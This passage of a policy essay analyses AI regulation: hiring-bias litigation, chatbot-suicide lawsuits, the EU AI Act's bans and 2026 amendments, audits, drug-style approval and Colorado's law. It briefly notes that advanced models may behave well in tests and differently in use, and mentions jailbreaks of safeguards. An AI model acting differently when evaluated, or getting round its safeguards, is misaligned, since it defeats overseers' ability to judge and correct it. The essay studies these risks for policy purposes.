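Workday then argued that federal age-discrimination law lets only employees, not applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, HR Dive reported. Lin rejected it, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal before the case was over, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday must also face claims under California law, Claims Journal reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

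No court had decided by then whether Workday's tools were biased. More than three years of litigation had mainly established who could sue and under which laws. That is a poor result for a principle that opened with "time is of the essence", although a new statute would have raised many of the same questions. Seyfarth Shaw doubts that many other private lawyers will take on large hiring cases, because such cases are expensive and the people harmed by a tool are hard to identify.

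### Lawsuits over chatbots

Families have brought other private cases under product liability and negligence law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument so early in the case and let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

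In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility and listed Section 230 among its defences. The family in such a case must prove that the chatbot's design contributed to the death, which is difficult when the person had other troubles.

State attorneys general can take on some of the work that federal agencies have dropped, and several sued OpenAI in October 2026. Unlike most families, a state can pay for a long investigation. It can also claim that a company misled the public. This is usually easier to prove than that a product caused a particular death, because the state can compare the company's public statements with what its staff knew.

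Because consumer law is broadly worded, officials can also use it for purposes the three groups never intended. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat AI outputs as deceptive if the administration considered them "ideologically motivated", according to Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort to Distort* (2026). Free Press called this an unconstitutional attempt to police speech. The ACLU (2026) also pointed out that the First Amendment protects some uses of AI models. EPIC (2026) responded with its own list of dangers, including fraud and employment discrimination.

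### Harms that lawsuits miss

People can't sue over a harm they haven't noticed. Mobley received a rejection email at 1:50 in the morning, which suggested that software had made the decision. Most rejected applicants have no such sign, and none can see how many men and women passed the screening. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting employers' annual figures on the race and sex of their staff. These figures cover employees, not applicants, so they never showed pass rates, but an unusual mix of staff could give an investigator a reason to ask for those rates.

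Other victims know they have been harmed but can't find out who did it. A person who loses savings to a phone scam that uses a cloned voice may never learn who made the call or which model produced the voice. Existing law forbids the fraud, but no one can be sued or prosecuted until someone responsible is identified.

A defendant may also be unable to pay. Suppose a company can pay at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $100 million. The company would therefore lose money by spending $500 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though society would benefit. Courts can't correct this with larger awards, because the company couldn't pay them, and no award would bring back people who had died in a pandemic. Somebody has to check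 the model for this kind of danger before it is released or stolen.

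## Outright bans on certain uses of AI and of data

The zero-trust framework's second principle is bright-line rules, which are attractive because they leave less to prove. A woman who sues an employer over biased hiring software has to show a disparity, and the employer can then try to justify it. If the law banned the software, she would only have to show that the employer had used it.

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a bright-line rule, whereas a law telling people to drive at a reasonable speed would be a flexible standard. An officer with a radar gun can enforce the limit, while enforcing the standard would require an argument about traffic and weather for every driver. But the limit penalises someone who drives at 35 on an empty road and allows someone to drive at 30 in thick fog.

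Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC wanted rules that officials could administer easily. An agency enforcing a ban has to prove only that a company did what the ban forbids, not that anyone was harmed, so it needs fewer experts and less time. If the law instead requires products to be reasonable, a company can argue in every case that its product is, and the companies with the most lawyers will probably win that argument most often. Lobbyists can still press for exceptions while legislators are drafting a ban, but they have much less to argue about once it passes.

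The groups also distrusted the main alternative, a system based on audits, especially if companies audited themselves. They thought it might appear strong but would in practice empower the industry's leaders, overburden small businesses and make the law harder to enforce.

### The case against relying on audits

An audit checks a system or a company against a standard. The company can do this itself (a first-party audit), hire a contractor (second-party) or submit to an independent body (third-party). By 2023 Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and Amazon had publicised tools for auditing their own software, and other firms were selling audits. Kak and Myers West argued in AI Now's April report that audits should not be the main policy response to harmful AI.

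Part of their argument is technical. Nobody had agreed on which harms an algorithm auditor should look for or how to measure them, whereas an accountant knows what a company's books should look like. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of online platforms for "systemic risks", a term so broad that the consultancy Deloitte proposed to apply its own methods. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any template. Kak and Myers West had more confidence in narrow inspections by regulators. For example, when the Australian competition authority examined the ranking algorithm at Trivago, a hotel-search site, its officials knew which law they suspected the company of breaking.

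Critics of audits also have a political concern. Auditors mostly examine software apart from the business that uses it, so they seldom address a question that Kak and Myers West take from Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" Companies can treat audits as a cost of doing business, and may support them to avoid stricter rules. Microsoft supported a Washington State facial recognition law that required audits and consultation, although many campaigners had wanted to stop the police from using the technology. Outside auditors also often depend on the company's cooperation. In August 2021, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook.

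Some harms, however, stay hidden until somebody looks for them in the data. In a 2019 study that Kak and Myers West cite, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, the software underestimated how much care Black patients needed. A doctor could not have noticed this from a single case. Correcting the error would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A ban would not have been the right remedy, since few people want to stop hospitals from identifying their sickest patients.

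Kak and Myers West accept part of this reply. They credit journalists and researchers with exposing failures by testing opaque systems, and they would welcome audits alongside clear prohibitions. The zero-trust framework would require annual assessments of each system's effects on civil rights and privacy, with independent auditors given full access to the data. They therefore object to audits that companies control, or that legislators adopt in place of stricter rules. This objection is persuasive against the voluntary schemes of 2023, but it has little force against an independent audit that checks compliance with a specific law and leads to penalties.

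### What the framework would forbid

The framework lists five uses of AI that governments should never permit:

1. Emotion recognition, or the use of biometrics (measurements of the body or behaviour, such as a face, voice or walk) to infer psychological states.
2. Predictive policing, in which software forecasts who will commit crimes or where.
3. Remote biometric identification, including facial recognition in public spaces.
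4. Social scoring, which rates people on their conduct or characteristics.
5. Fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers, including those whom a company classifies as independent contractors.

The groups called these uses "fundamentally incompatible with human rights" and allowed no exceptions. They also gave no definitions, which a statute would need.

Critics give two reasons for banning emotion recognition. The first is that it may not work, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The second, held by Kak and Myers West, is that employers should not infer what workers feel in order to make more money from them. A permanent ban needs the second reason, because the first would weaken if the technology improved.

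The framework would also restrict the data that companies use to build and run such systems through data minimisation, which limits the collection and use of personal data to what a requested service needs. The GDPR already contains a general version, under which a company must show that its use of data is necessary and proportionate. Kak and Myers West thought regulators had enforced this rule badly, partly because "necessary" and "proportionate" leave so much room for argument. For example, a company may claim that it needs almost unlimited data to maximise its advertising revenue. They saw a rare success in Sweden, where the data protection authority ruled out using facial recognition to take attendance in schools because the method was disproportionate to the purpose.

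Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC proposed to replace much of this argument with prohibitions. They would ban most secondary uses of personal data and most disclosure to third parties, and they added three specific rules:

- Companies could collect or process sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a product or service that the person had requested. The groups took their definition from a bipartisan privacy bill, which counted health, biometric and precise location data as sensitive.
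- Nobody could collect or process biometric data in education, workplaces, housing or hiring.
- Companies could not engage in surveillance advertising, which targets people on the basis of data about their behaviour.

A ban on processing workers' faces would also stop employers from running emotion recognition on them, whatever the vendor calls the product. The ban on surveillance advertising is partly about competition, like the framework's proposal to separate cloud providers from AI developers. If a law only stopped companies from sharing data with one another, Google could keep using the data it collects itself, while smaller rivals would lose the data they get from others. A ban on surveillance advertising would also restrict how Google uses its own data.

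The rule on sensitive data would impede some audits. A lender can't check whether its software rejects more disabled applicants without knowing who is disabled, and the framework makes no exception for such a check. By contrast, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets more companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. The digital-rights network EDRi and eight other organisations objected, in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), that this could make the use of such data normal rather than exceptional. Their worry is reasonable, but the framework calls for civil-rights audits as well as a strict limit on data, and it would need some exception of this kind to have both.

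The framework adds bans on three uses of generative AI: distributing sexual deepfakes without consent, wilfully deceiving people to impede their right to vote, and impersonating someone for gain or to injure or defraud others. The bans on deceiving voters and on impersonation depend on intent, so a prosecutor would have to prove what the person was trying to do, which is difficult. All three bans seem to apply to the person who misuses a generator, not to the company that made it.

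### Hard cases for the bans

Some lorries carry a camera that watches the driver's eyelids and sounds an alarm when they droop. It is unclear whether this counts as inferring a psychological state, but the camera would process biometric data in a workplace, which the framework forbids without exception. The same camera in a family car would probably be lawful. If officials applied the framework literally, they would ban the camera in lorries, even though its alarm could prevent some crashes.

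EU legislators avoided this result by defining fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions, in the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give detecting drivers' fatigue as an example of what the ban on emotion recognition does not cover. But an employer may measure workers' boredom or stress only where a lapse in concentration would be dangerous, such as around hazardous machinery, and may not use the readings to judge their performance. Software that looks for burnout remains illegal, even if an employer calls it a health measure.

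The limit on reuse is part of the safety exception for emotion recognition. A fatigue alarm is not emotion recognition, so the limit doesn't automatically protect a driver whose alarms end up in a disciplinary file. The driver would have to rely on data protection law. A rule that allowed the alarm but barred the employer from seeing or keeping the record would be almost as easy to enforce as a total ban and would lead to fewer deaths.

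Whether to ban face search for a missing child is a harder choice. To find one face, the police have to scan everyone who passes the cameras. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a group of stations in a day and the system wrongly matches one in 10,000. The police would get about ten false alarms and at most one correct match. Officers can check ten alarms, so a stronger objection than the errors is that the police would have scanned 100,000 people, and the equipment would still be there when somebody proposed using it against shoplifters.

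The framework's ban would prevent that expansion, but it might also deprive a family of the fastest way to find a missing child. Whether that trade-off is justified depends partly on how often live facial recognition succeeds when other methods fail, and the three groups offered no figures. The AI Act allows the search under conditions. In one of the European Commission's examples, police with concrete indications that a kidnapper is moving a child by car may use live facial recognition, but they must limit the area and duration. If a vulnerable adult disappears and nobody suspects a crime, the search may not count as law enforcement. In that case the Act's ban does not apply, and the police need only follow the GDPR.

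The ban on fully automated hiring is the easiest to evade. Suppose a manager approves 300 automated rejections at two seconds each, without opening an application. On paper, a person made every decision. The Amsterdam judges looked past this kind of formality in the Uber case, and a regulator could do the same by asking how long the manager spent and how often they overruled the software. But the ban then becomes a standard again, and an employer who expects these questions can tell the manager to wait thirty seconds before each approval and overrule one rejection in a hundred.

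A legislature could restore a clear line by forbidding employers to use any software to rank or reject applicants. This would be simple to enforce, but it would also stop a hospital with 5,000 applications from automatically removing people without a nursing licence, and it would leave the screening to tired people with biases of their own. Banning particular inputs, such as an applicant's facial expressions, would block fewer useful uses, and an inspector could check whether the software uses them.

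### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act provides a large-scale test of such bans. Article 5 began to apply on February 2, 2025, six months after the Act entered into force, and originally prohibited eight practices. Its text, reproduced in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, partly matches four of the framework's five bans:

| The framework's ban | What Article 5 prohibits | What Article 5 leaves out |
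|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work and in education | Medical and safety uses, and use on customers |
| Predictive policing | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Forecasts of where crime will happen, and support for human assessments based on facts linked to a crime |
| Remote biometric identification | Live identification in public places for law enforcement | Three police exceptions, searches of recorded footage, and private use |
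| Social scoring | Scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context | Scores that lead to neither |
| Fully automated hiring, firing and management | No equivalent ban | The whole practice, though other parts of the Act regulate software for hiring and managing workers |

The other four original prohibitions cover harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, indiscriminately scraping images of faces for recognition databases, and using biometrics to sort people by traits such as race or sexual orientation.

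Of the banned practices, social scoring is the closest match to the Dutch childcare-benefits model, and the ban might have covered it. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates how likely benefit recipients are to commit fraud from irrelevant data such as ethnic origin. The Dutch tax authority could have argued that citizenship was relevant, but the country's data protection regulator found its use of nationality discriminatory.

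Article 5's ban on predictive policing is much narrower than the framework's. It does not cover software that forecasts where crime will happen, although such software can harm the same residents as predictions about individuals. The software may send more officers to districts where the police already make the most arrests. Those officers make further arrests, which then become evidence that the forecast was right.

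The ban on live identification would also not have applied to Rite Aid, because a shop that looks for thieves on its own behalf is not acting for law enforcement. Article 5 leaves such use to data protection law. Under the Commission's guidelines, police may not use live facial recognition to identify a shoplifter. The framework would prohibit both shops and police from using live facial recognition.

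Police may use live identification only to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. The crime must be one of 16 kinds listed in the Act, from murder to environmental crime, and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police may scan a festival crowd for a particular drug trafficker whom they have reason to expect there, but not in the general hope of finding wanted people.

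The exceptions require a demanding procedure. A country must first pass its own law allowing the practice. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. This procedure offers real protection, but it also requires the judgement and paperwork that a bright-line rule is supposed to avoid. The Commission says that applying Article 5 requires "a case-by-case assessment".

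EDRi and its allies objected that the bans still let police and migration authorities use emotion recognition, and let European companies export systems they are not allowed to sell at home.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000.

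It is hard to judge how well regulators have enforced the original bans. The European Union acknowledged in its 2026 regulation that member states were late setting up the Act's governance. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported that the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators had opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexual images, such as those made with the Grok tool on the social network X. These investigations are poor evidence about the original bans, because they began before Article 5 covered such images and Britain is outside the EU.

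The 2026 regulation added two prohibitions, which took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that both bans treat companies and users differently. A company may not sell a system designed to make such material, or a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A user breaks either ban only by using a system in order to make the material.

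The framework would have punished the spread of sexual deepfakes, whereas the EU also targets the tools used to make them. This makes sense, because one company is easier to find than thousands of anonymous users. But the word "reasonable" makes part of the ban a flexible standard, so regulators will have to judge whether a company's filters, and its training of the model to refuse requests for sexual deepfakes, match the state of the art.

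EDRi and its allies, three of which had signed the 2023 letter to Sunak, agreed that the harms were severe but called the ban on intimate material rushed and possibly too broad. They feared that companies would remove lawful sexual content, including health information, as a precaution. The AI Act already let the Commission propose new prohibitions every year after public consultation, and they thought legislators should have used that route. Their criticism shows a weakness of bans that the framework hardly discussed. Legislators must either foresee a harmful use or ban it after it appears, and bans written in a hurry define the use badly.

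The amendments offer some support for the idea that bans withstand lobbying. After pressure from industry, legislators postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including hiring software, until December 2027 or later, partly because technical standards were not ready. They left the eight original bans in force. A ban needs no technical standard, so its opponents had one less reason to ask for a delay. But national governments had already secured the police exceptions during negotiations over the Act.

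### Banning a use or withholding a model

The closest the frontier paper comes to a ban is the last level of its release protocol, under which a developer withholds a model, whatever customers intend to do with it, if it poses a severe risk that no safeguard can reliably contain. The framework's five bans prohibit particular uses regardless of the technology, so they cover a simple program that analyses call-centre workers' voices as well as a large language model that does the same.

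Banning a use of AI works well when the user is an employer or a police force, because inspectors can visit it and courts can fine it. A ban does little to stop someone who wants to make a biological weapon, which is already a crime. Withholding the model stops that person without anyone having to find them first, unless the model is stolen. But it also keeps the model from vaccine researchers, whereas a ban on one use leaves other uses legal.

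The frontier rule has a firm consequence, but it applies only once somebody decides that a risk is severe and the safeguards are inadequate. The developer does much of the testing behind that decision, even when outside experts are involved, so Kak and Myers West's objections to audits without agreed standards apply fully. Anderljung and colleagues could answer that nobody can write a bright-line rule against an ability nobody has foreseen. A fixed limit on computing power would be easier to enforce, but they had reasons to doubt that it would keep covering the right models.

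The EU's new prohibitions combine the two approaches by forbidding a use and requiring safeguards in the general-purpose systems that make it possible. They also bring back the problem of jailbreaks, which Anderljung and colleagues had cited as a reason to regulate models and not only their uses. But EDRi and its allies warned that a company should not be liable merely because somebody can jailbreak its system. The regulation takes a middle position by requiring companies to guard against foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification, and to correct any misuse that they observe or that people report.

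## Making companies prove that their systems are not harmful

A ban works only for uses that legislators have foreseen and are willing to forbid. The zero-trust framework's third principle covers everything else, from tenant-screening software to the large language models behind chatbots. It would require companies to prove at each phase of a system's life that the system is not harmful.

A burden of proof determines who gathers the evidence, how strong it must be, and who loses if it is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, the prosecution gathers the evidence and loses unless it proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In American drug regulation, the company runs the trials and can't sell the drug unless it satisfies the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. Legislators can also separate these parts, for example by making an AI company pay for every test but still letting it sell a product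 whose tests were inconclusive. The frontier paper and the zero-trust framework would both have made companies supply much of the evidence, so they differed mainly on how strong it had to be and what should happen when it fell short.

### What a company would have to show

The idea came from AI Now's April 2023 report, in which Kak and Myers West put it first among four strategic priorities. They objected that the public and regulators had to keep finding harms that had already occurred. They compared AI mainly with finance, where a large bank's decisions can damage the whole economy in ways nobody can predict in detail, and the damage falls hardest on people who are already badly off. After repeated crises, they wrote, it became widely accepted that financial firms must show they are limiting the danger. They thought food and medicine regulation worked in much the same way.

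The proposals never made it quite clear what a company would have to prove. Kak and Myers West wrote of companies showing that they do no harm, but also of companies showing that they comply with the law, which is much easier. A hiring program, for example, can comply with every law and still turn away some good applicants. If companies had to prove that their products were literally harmless, they could not sell any. In August, Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC used both ideas and added that serious harms must be "provably accounted for before deployment".

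The framework's detailed duties suggest something milder. Before release, a company would have to:

- record how it looked for reasonably foreseeable harms, and how it proposes to reduce them "where that is possible";
- show that the system works as intended and as advertised;
- show that it complies with the law and with the five protections in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which cover safety and effectiveness, discrimination, privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives;
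- carry out any further tests or changes that regulators ask for.

Each company's duties would depend on its role in the supply chain. A public version of the documents would go into a federal database.

After release, the annual assessments and independent audits would begin. The company would also run a complaints system, report serious risks quickly, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and explain how they can opt out or reach a human where that is possible. Makers of generative AI would have to follow new standards for labelling the origin of images and other media.

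The three groups did not say how strong the evidence must be, or what should happen to a system with a foreseeable harm that nobody can reduce. The burden of proof would make the most difference in the second case.

### The comparison with drug approval

Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC explained their third principle by describing how a drug reaches the market. Each stage has a rough counterpart among their proposals for AI, except for the permission that a drug company needs before it tests on people:

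| Stage | What a drug company does | Closest duty for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Screens thousands of compounds, tests the promising ones on animals and documents their safety | Record how it looked for foreseeable harms |
| Permission for trials | Submits detailed plans to the FDA before giving the drug to people | None |
| Clinical trials | Tests the drug in three phases, usually on healthy volunteers first and then on patients | Run tests suited to the type of system |
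| Review | Submits its research so that the FDA can decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use | Show that the system is lawful and works as advertised |
| After approval | Labels the drug, monitors it, discloses side effects and applies again before making significant changes | Assess the system every year, report serious risks and inform users |

Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved. The three groups wanted AI companies to develop products knowing, as drug companies do, that a regulator might well reject them.

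But the FDA approves drugs that cause harm if their benefits outweigh their risks. Chemotherapy can make patients very ill, and the agency approves it because untreated cancer is usually worse. The three groups mentioned this weighing when they described drug regulation, but left benefits out of the principle they based on it, so their rule, taken literally, is stricter than the FDA's.

The comparison also fits badly for misuse. The groups noted that a drug company is not liable for harm caused by a doctor's negligence or a patient's misuse. Deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers that Anderljung and colleagues feared from frontier models. If AI developers had the same protection, they would have less reason to prevent misuse.

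The groups said they were not necessarily calling for an "FDA for AI". They thought AI regulation would have to move much faster and be more elastic than drug regulation. Yet they wrote that regulators may demand more testing or modifications "before approval", and that the public documents should appear "upon approval". A company that can't release a system without a regulator's approval needs a licence, even if no new agency issues it. Existing agencies would have to do work that some have never done. The EEOC, for example, investigates complaints about hiring software but does not approve the software before employers use it.

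This licence would also cover far more systems than frontier licensing, because the framework's requirements apply to "large-scale AI models and automated decision systems". These systems include software for hiring, lending and renting homes, much of which comes from small companies. Groups that were suspicious of licensing had therefore proposed something close to a much wider version of it.

### When the evidence is inconclusive

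Suppose a company tests a chatbot 3,000 times and it never gives a dangerous answer. If the chatbot failed once in every 1,000 uses on average, its chance of passing 3,000 independent tests would be about 5% (0.999^3,000). The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 1 in 1,000. But a chatbot used 100 million times could still give almost 100,000 dangerous answers.

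More testing helps, but slowly:

| Independent tests with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Failures this would allow in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | About 1 in 1 million | 100 |

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, so the tests haven't shown that the chatbot is harmful either. If the company tried 100 wordings of each of 30 questions, it might have learned little more than it would have from 30 tests. And people who want a dangerous answer keep changing the prompt until one works, rather than typing questions at random.

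Under the frontier paper's protocol, a company could release this chatbot. Anderljung and colleagues reserved unrestricted release only for models that are "incredibly unlikely" to pose severe risks. But a company could sell a model with no known severe risk and considerable uncertainty under monitoring. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move to the lowest risk category, which has no extra restrictions, even if the initial evidence of its safety was weak.

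A year of use by millions of people tests a model in more ways than any laboratory could, but a year without apparent harm is reassuring only if the company would have noticed the danger. Someone using a chatbot to plan a biological attack would try to hide it and might need more than a year. The frontier paper's default also relies on the company being able to withdraw the model, which is why Anderljung and colleagues advised against publishing a model's weights until it appears sufficiently safe.

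The zero-trust framework would require the company to keep the chatbot off the market until it had proved that the chatbot was not harmful. On a strict reading, 3,000 clean tests would not be enough for a product with 100 million uses, and it is hard to say what number would be. A workable rule has to require stronger evidence for worse harms, which the framework does not do. If the failure is recommending a restaurant that has closed, 300 tests would be plenty, but if it is helping to start a pandemic, even the last row of the table is alarming.

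Withholding a system can also harm people. One of the framework's own examples is a tool that detects early signs of disease. If such a tool would catch 500 cancers a year that doctors miss, two years of extra testing would lead to 1,000 late diagnoses. The people harmed by this delay are hard to identify, so they rarely have anyone to campaign for them.

The burden is much lighter for some of the systems the critics cared about most. The vendor of a hiring program can test it on old applications before selling it. If the program passes half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women, the vendor can be 95% confident that the women's true pass rate is at least nine-tenths of the men's, well above the four-fifths guideline. This doesn't prove that the program is harmless, and an employer with different applicants may get different results. But the harm is common enough to measure with data the vendor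 can get, so requiring the test before employers use the program is reasonable.

Releasing such systems first and learning from the results would also be wrong. The Dutch tax authority in effect did this with a model for childcare benefits, and many of the affected families were still waiting for compensation more than ten years after the model came into use.

### The conditions that make approval work

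A regulator that has decided how much evidence it wants may still be unable to get it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether drug-style approval could work for frontier models. Daniel Carpenter has also written a history of drug regulation at the FDA. They defined approval regulation as a system in which the regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may continue.

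The two powers reinforce each other. Officials can demand rigorous tests because they can refuse the product. A firm will test more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than the firm's own managers. Drug companies also make much of their profit from new products, so they have good reason to be honest with the agency that will judge the next one.

Carpenter and Ezell argued that requiring companies to prove safety works for drugs because of conditions that took decades to create. A drug is a particular molecule, so researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. Doctors already know many of the ways a drug can do harm, such as damaging the liver, and statisticians can estimate how often each one happens. Clinics, funding bodies and outside scientists take part in the trials, which makes a trial hard to hide. A company would also struggle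 to sell an unapproved drug, because insurers generally won't pay for it.

They found most of these conditions missing or weak for frontier AI. A customer can retrain a model or connect it to other software, and the result may carry different risks from the version that officials approved. A company that builds a product on someone else's model often lacks the access to test it properly. They shared the frontier paper's concern that somebody might steal a model before its release, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused. Small or foreign laboratories might also avoid the regulator, much as Kapoor and Narayanan had warned, although data centre operators could probably detect the largest training runs.

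Carpenter and Ezell's most serious objection concerns unforeseen harms, because regulators can't estimate the probability of an event they haven't thought of. They compared the problem to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training may also encourage advanced models to behave well during tests and differently in actual use.

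The FDA also has trouble getting companies to keep studying a drug once it is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cited a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. This is a problem for the frontier paper's default of monitored release, which depends on companies continuing to look for problems after they start earning money from the product.

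Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility of approval. American drug law began in 1906 without the power to keep new drugs off the market, and the science of clinical trials developed alongside regulation. AI regulators could likewise start with reporting duties and learn how to measure risks. But the two researchers admitted that gradual learning is a poor defence against an early catastrophe.

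Carpenter and Ezell were writing about frontier models, so their objections apply only partly to the framework's other targets. A hiring tool's main harms are well known and measurable, as the example of the 2,000 applications showed. But far more companies make and use such tools, and an employer can adjust one without anyone outside noticing. Carpenter and Ezell suspected that approval may work best in an industry with few firms. That would be a problem for the framework, which aimed to require approval for many more products while also reducing the dominance of the largest companies.

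### AI Now's later study of the FDA

The AI Now Institute returned to the FDA comparison a year after the framework appeared, in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). For the report, it brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss whether AI needed its own FDA. Many of them concluded, "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute itself took no position on a new agency.

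Its study found that drug-style approval suits particular applications better than foundation models because, much as Guha and colleagues argued, a general-purpose model has no single use to test. The institute suggested that financial regulators' approach to risks to the whole banking system might be a better guide for foundation models. It still wanted developers to document their models and training data, because companies that build on a model need this information to test their own products.

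This was a significant retreat from the framework, which had presented drug approval as a guide for both large language models and hiring software. It also reversed the frontier paper's priorities, because AI Now and the two Harvard researchers considered the most capable general-purpose models the hardest to approve.

The study's findings on timing strengthened the case for the third principle. According to the AI Now Institute, a regulator has the most power just before a product goes on sale, because the company still needs its approval. Recalls are much harder once customers depend on the product. But Congress gave the FDA power over drugs before they went on sale only after disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. It added proof of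 effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in other countries.

The requirement to prove effectiveness may be the most useful one to borrow. The institute complained that AI policy had concentrated on risks and taken the benefits for granted, although regulators need evidence of both to weigh them against each other. It is much easier for a company to test a specific claim that its product works than to show that nothing will ever go wrong. For example, regulators could make a firm that sells hiring software compare its predictions of applicants' job performance with how the people it recommended performed. If the predictions were no better than chance, an employer would have no good reason to accept even a small risk of discrimination. The requirement is less helpful for chatbots, because their makers seldom make such specific claims.

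The study also contrasted patients with job applicants. A doctor has a professional duty to choose drugs in the patient's interest, but an employer chooses hiring software for its own benefit and uses it on people who may not know about it. Clear warnings on the software would inform the employer but do little for the applicant.

Approval is expensive too. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, while the FTC, which has done much of the AI enforcement in the US, had $430 million in 2023. By one estimate, company fees paid for 65% of the FDA's work, which again raises the concern that companies could capture their regulator. An AI regulator might also have to run its tests on computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose models it would be judging.

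### Colorado's AI law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive law on AI, which focused on the systems that the critics worried about. Companies that developed or used "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or lending, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies using these systems would also have had to assess their effects, but nobody would have needed approval. If a developer had met the law's requirements, a court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care unless the state's attorney general showed otherwise. Companies would therefore have supplied much of the evidence, but the state would still have had to prove its case.

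The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) treats the change as a sign that opposition from industry and the Trump administration may be influencing some states, although the replacement had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

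Suppose a company in Denver uses software to rank applicants and rejects a woman partly because of her score. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the company must tell her that it uses such software. Within 30 days of the rejection, it must explain in plain language what part the software played and how she can find out more. She can correct false information about herself and ask a person to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software, must look at the relevant evidence and may not simply default to the software's output. The bill defines meaningful review better than most laws do, and Uber's team in Kraków would probably not have met its standard.

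These rights would help her discover that software had influenced the decision. But the company doesn't have to test whether the software rejects more women than men, and she has no right to see such figures if they exist. To win a discrimination case, she would still have to get the figures and prove her claim under older laws. The new law does say that complying with it is no defence in such a case.

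Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a company will usually have 60 days to fix a correctable violation before the state sues, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it needed an extra two-fifths of one employee. That little extra staff could hardly have checked companies' proof that their systems were not harmful.

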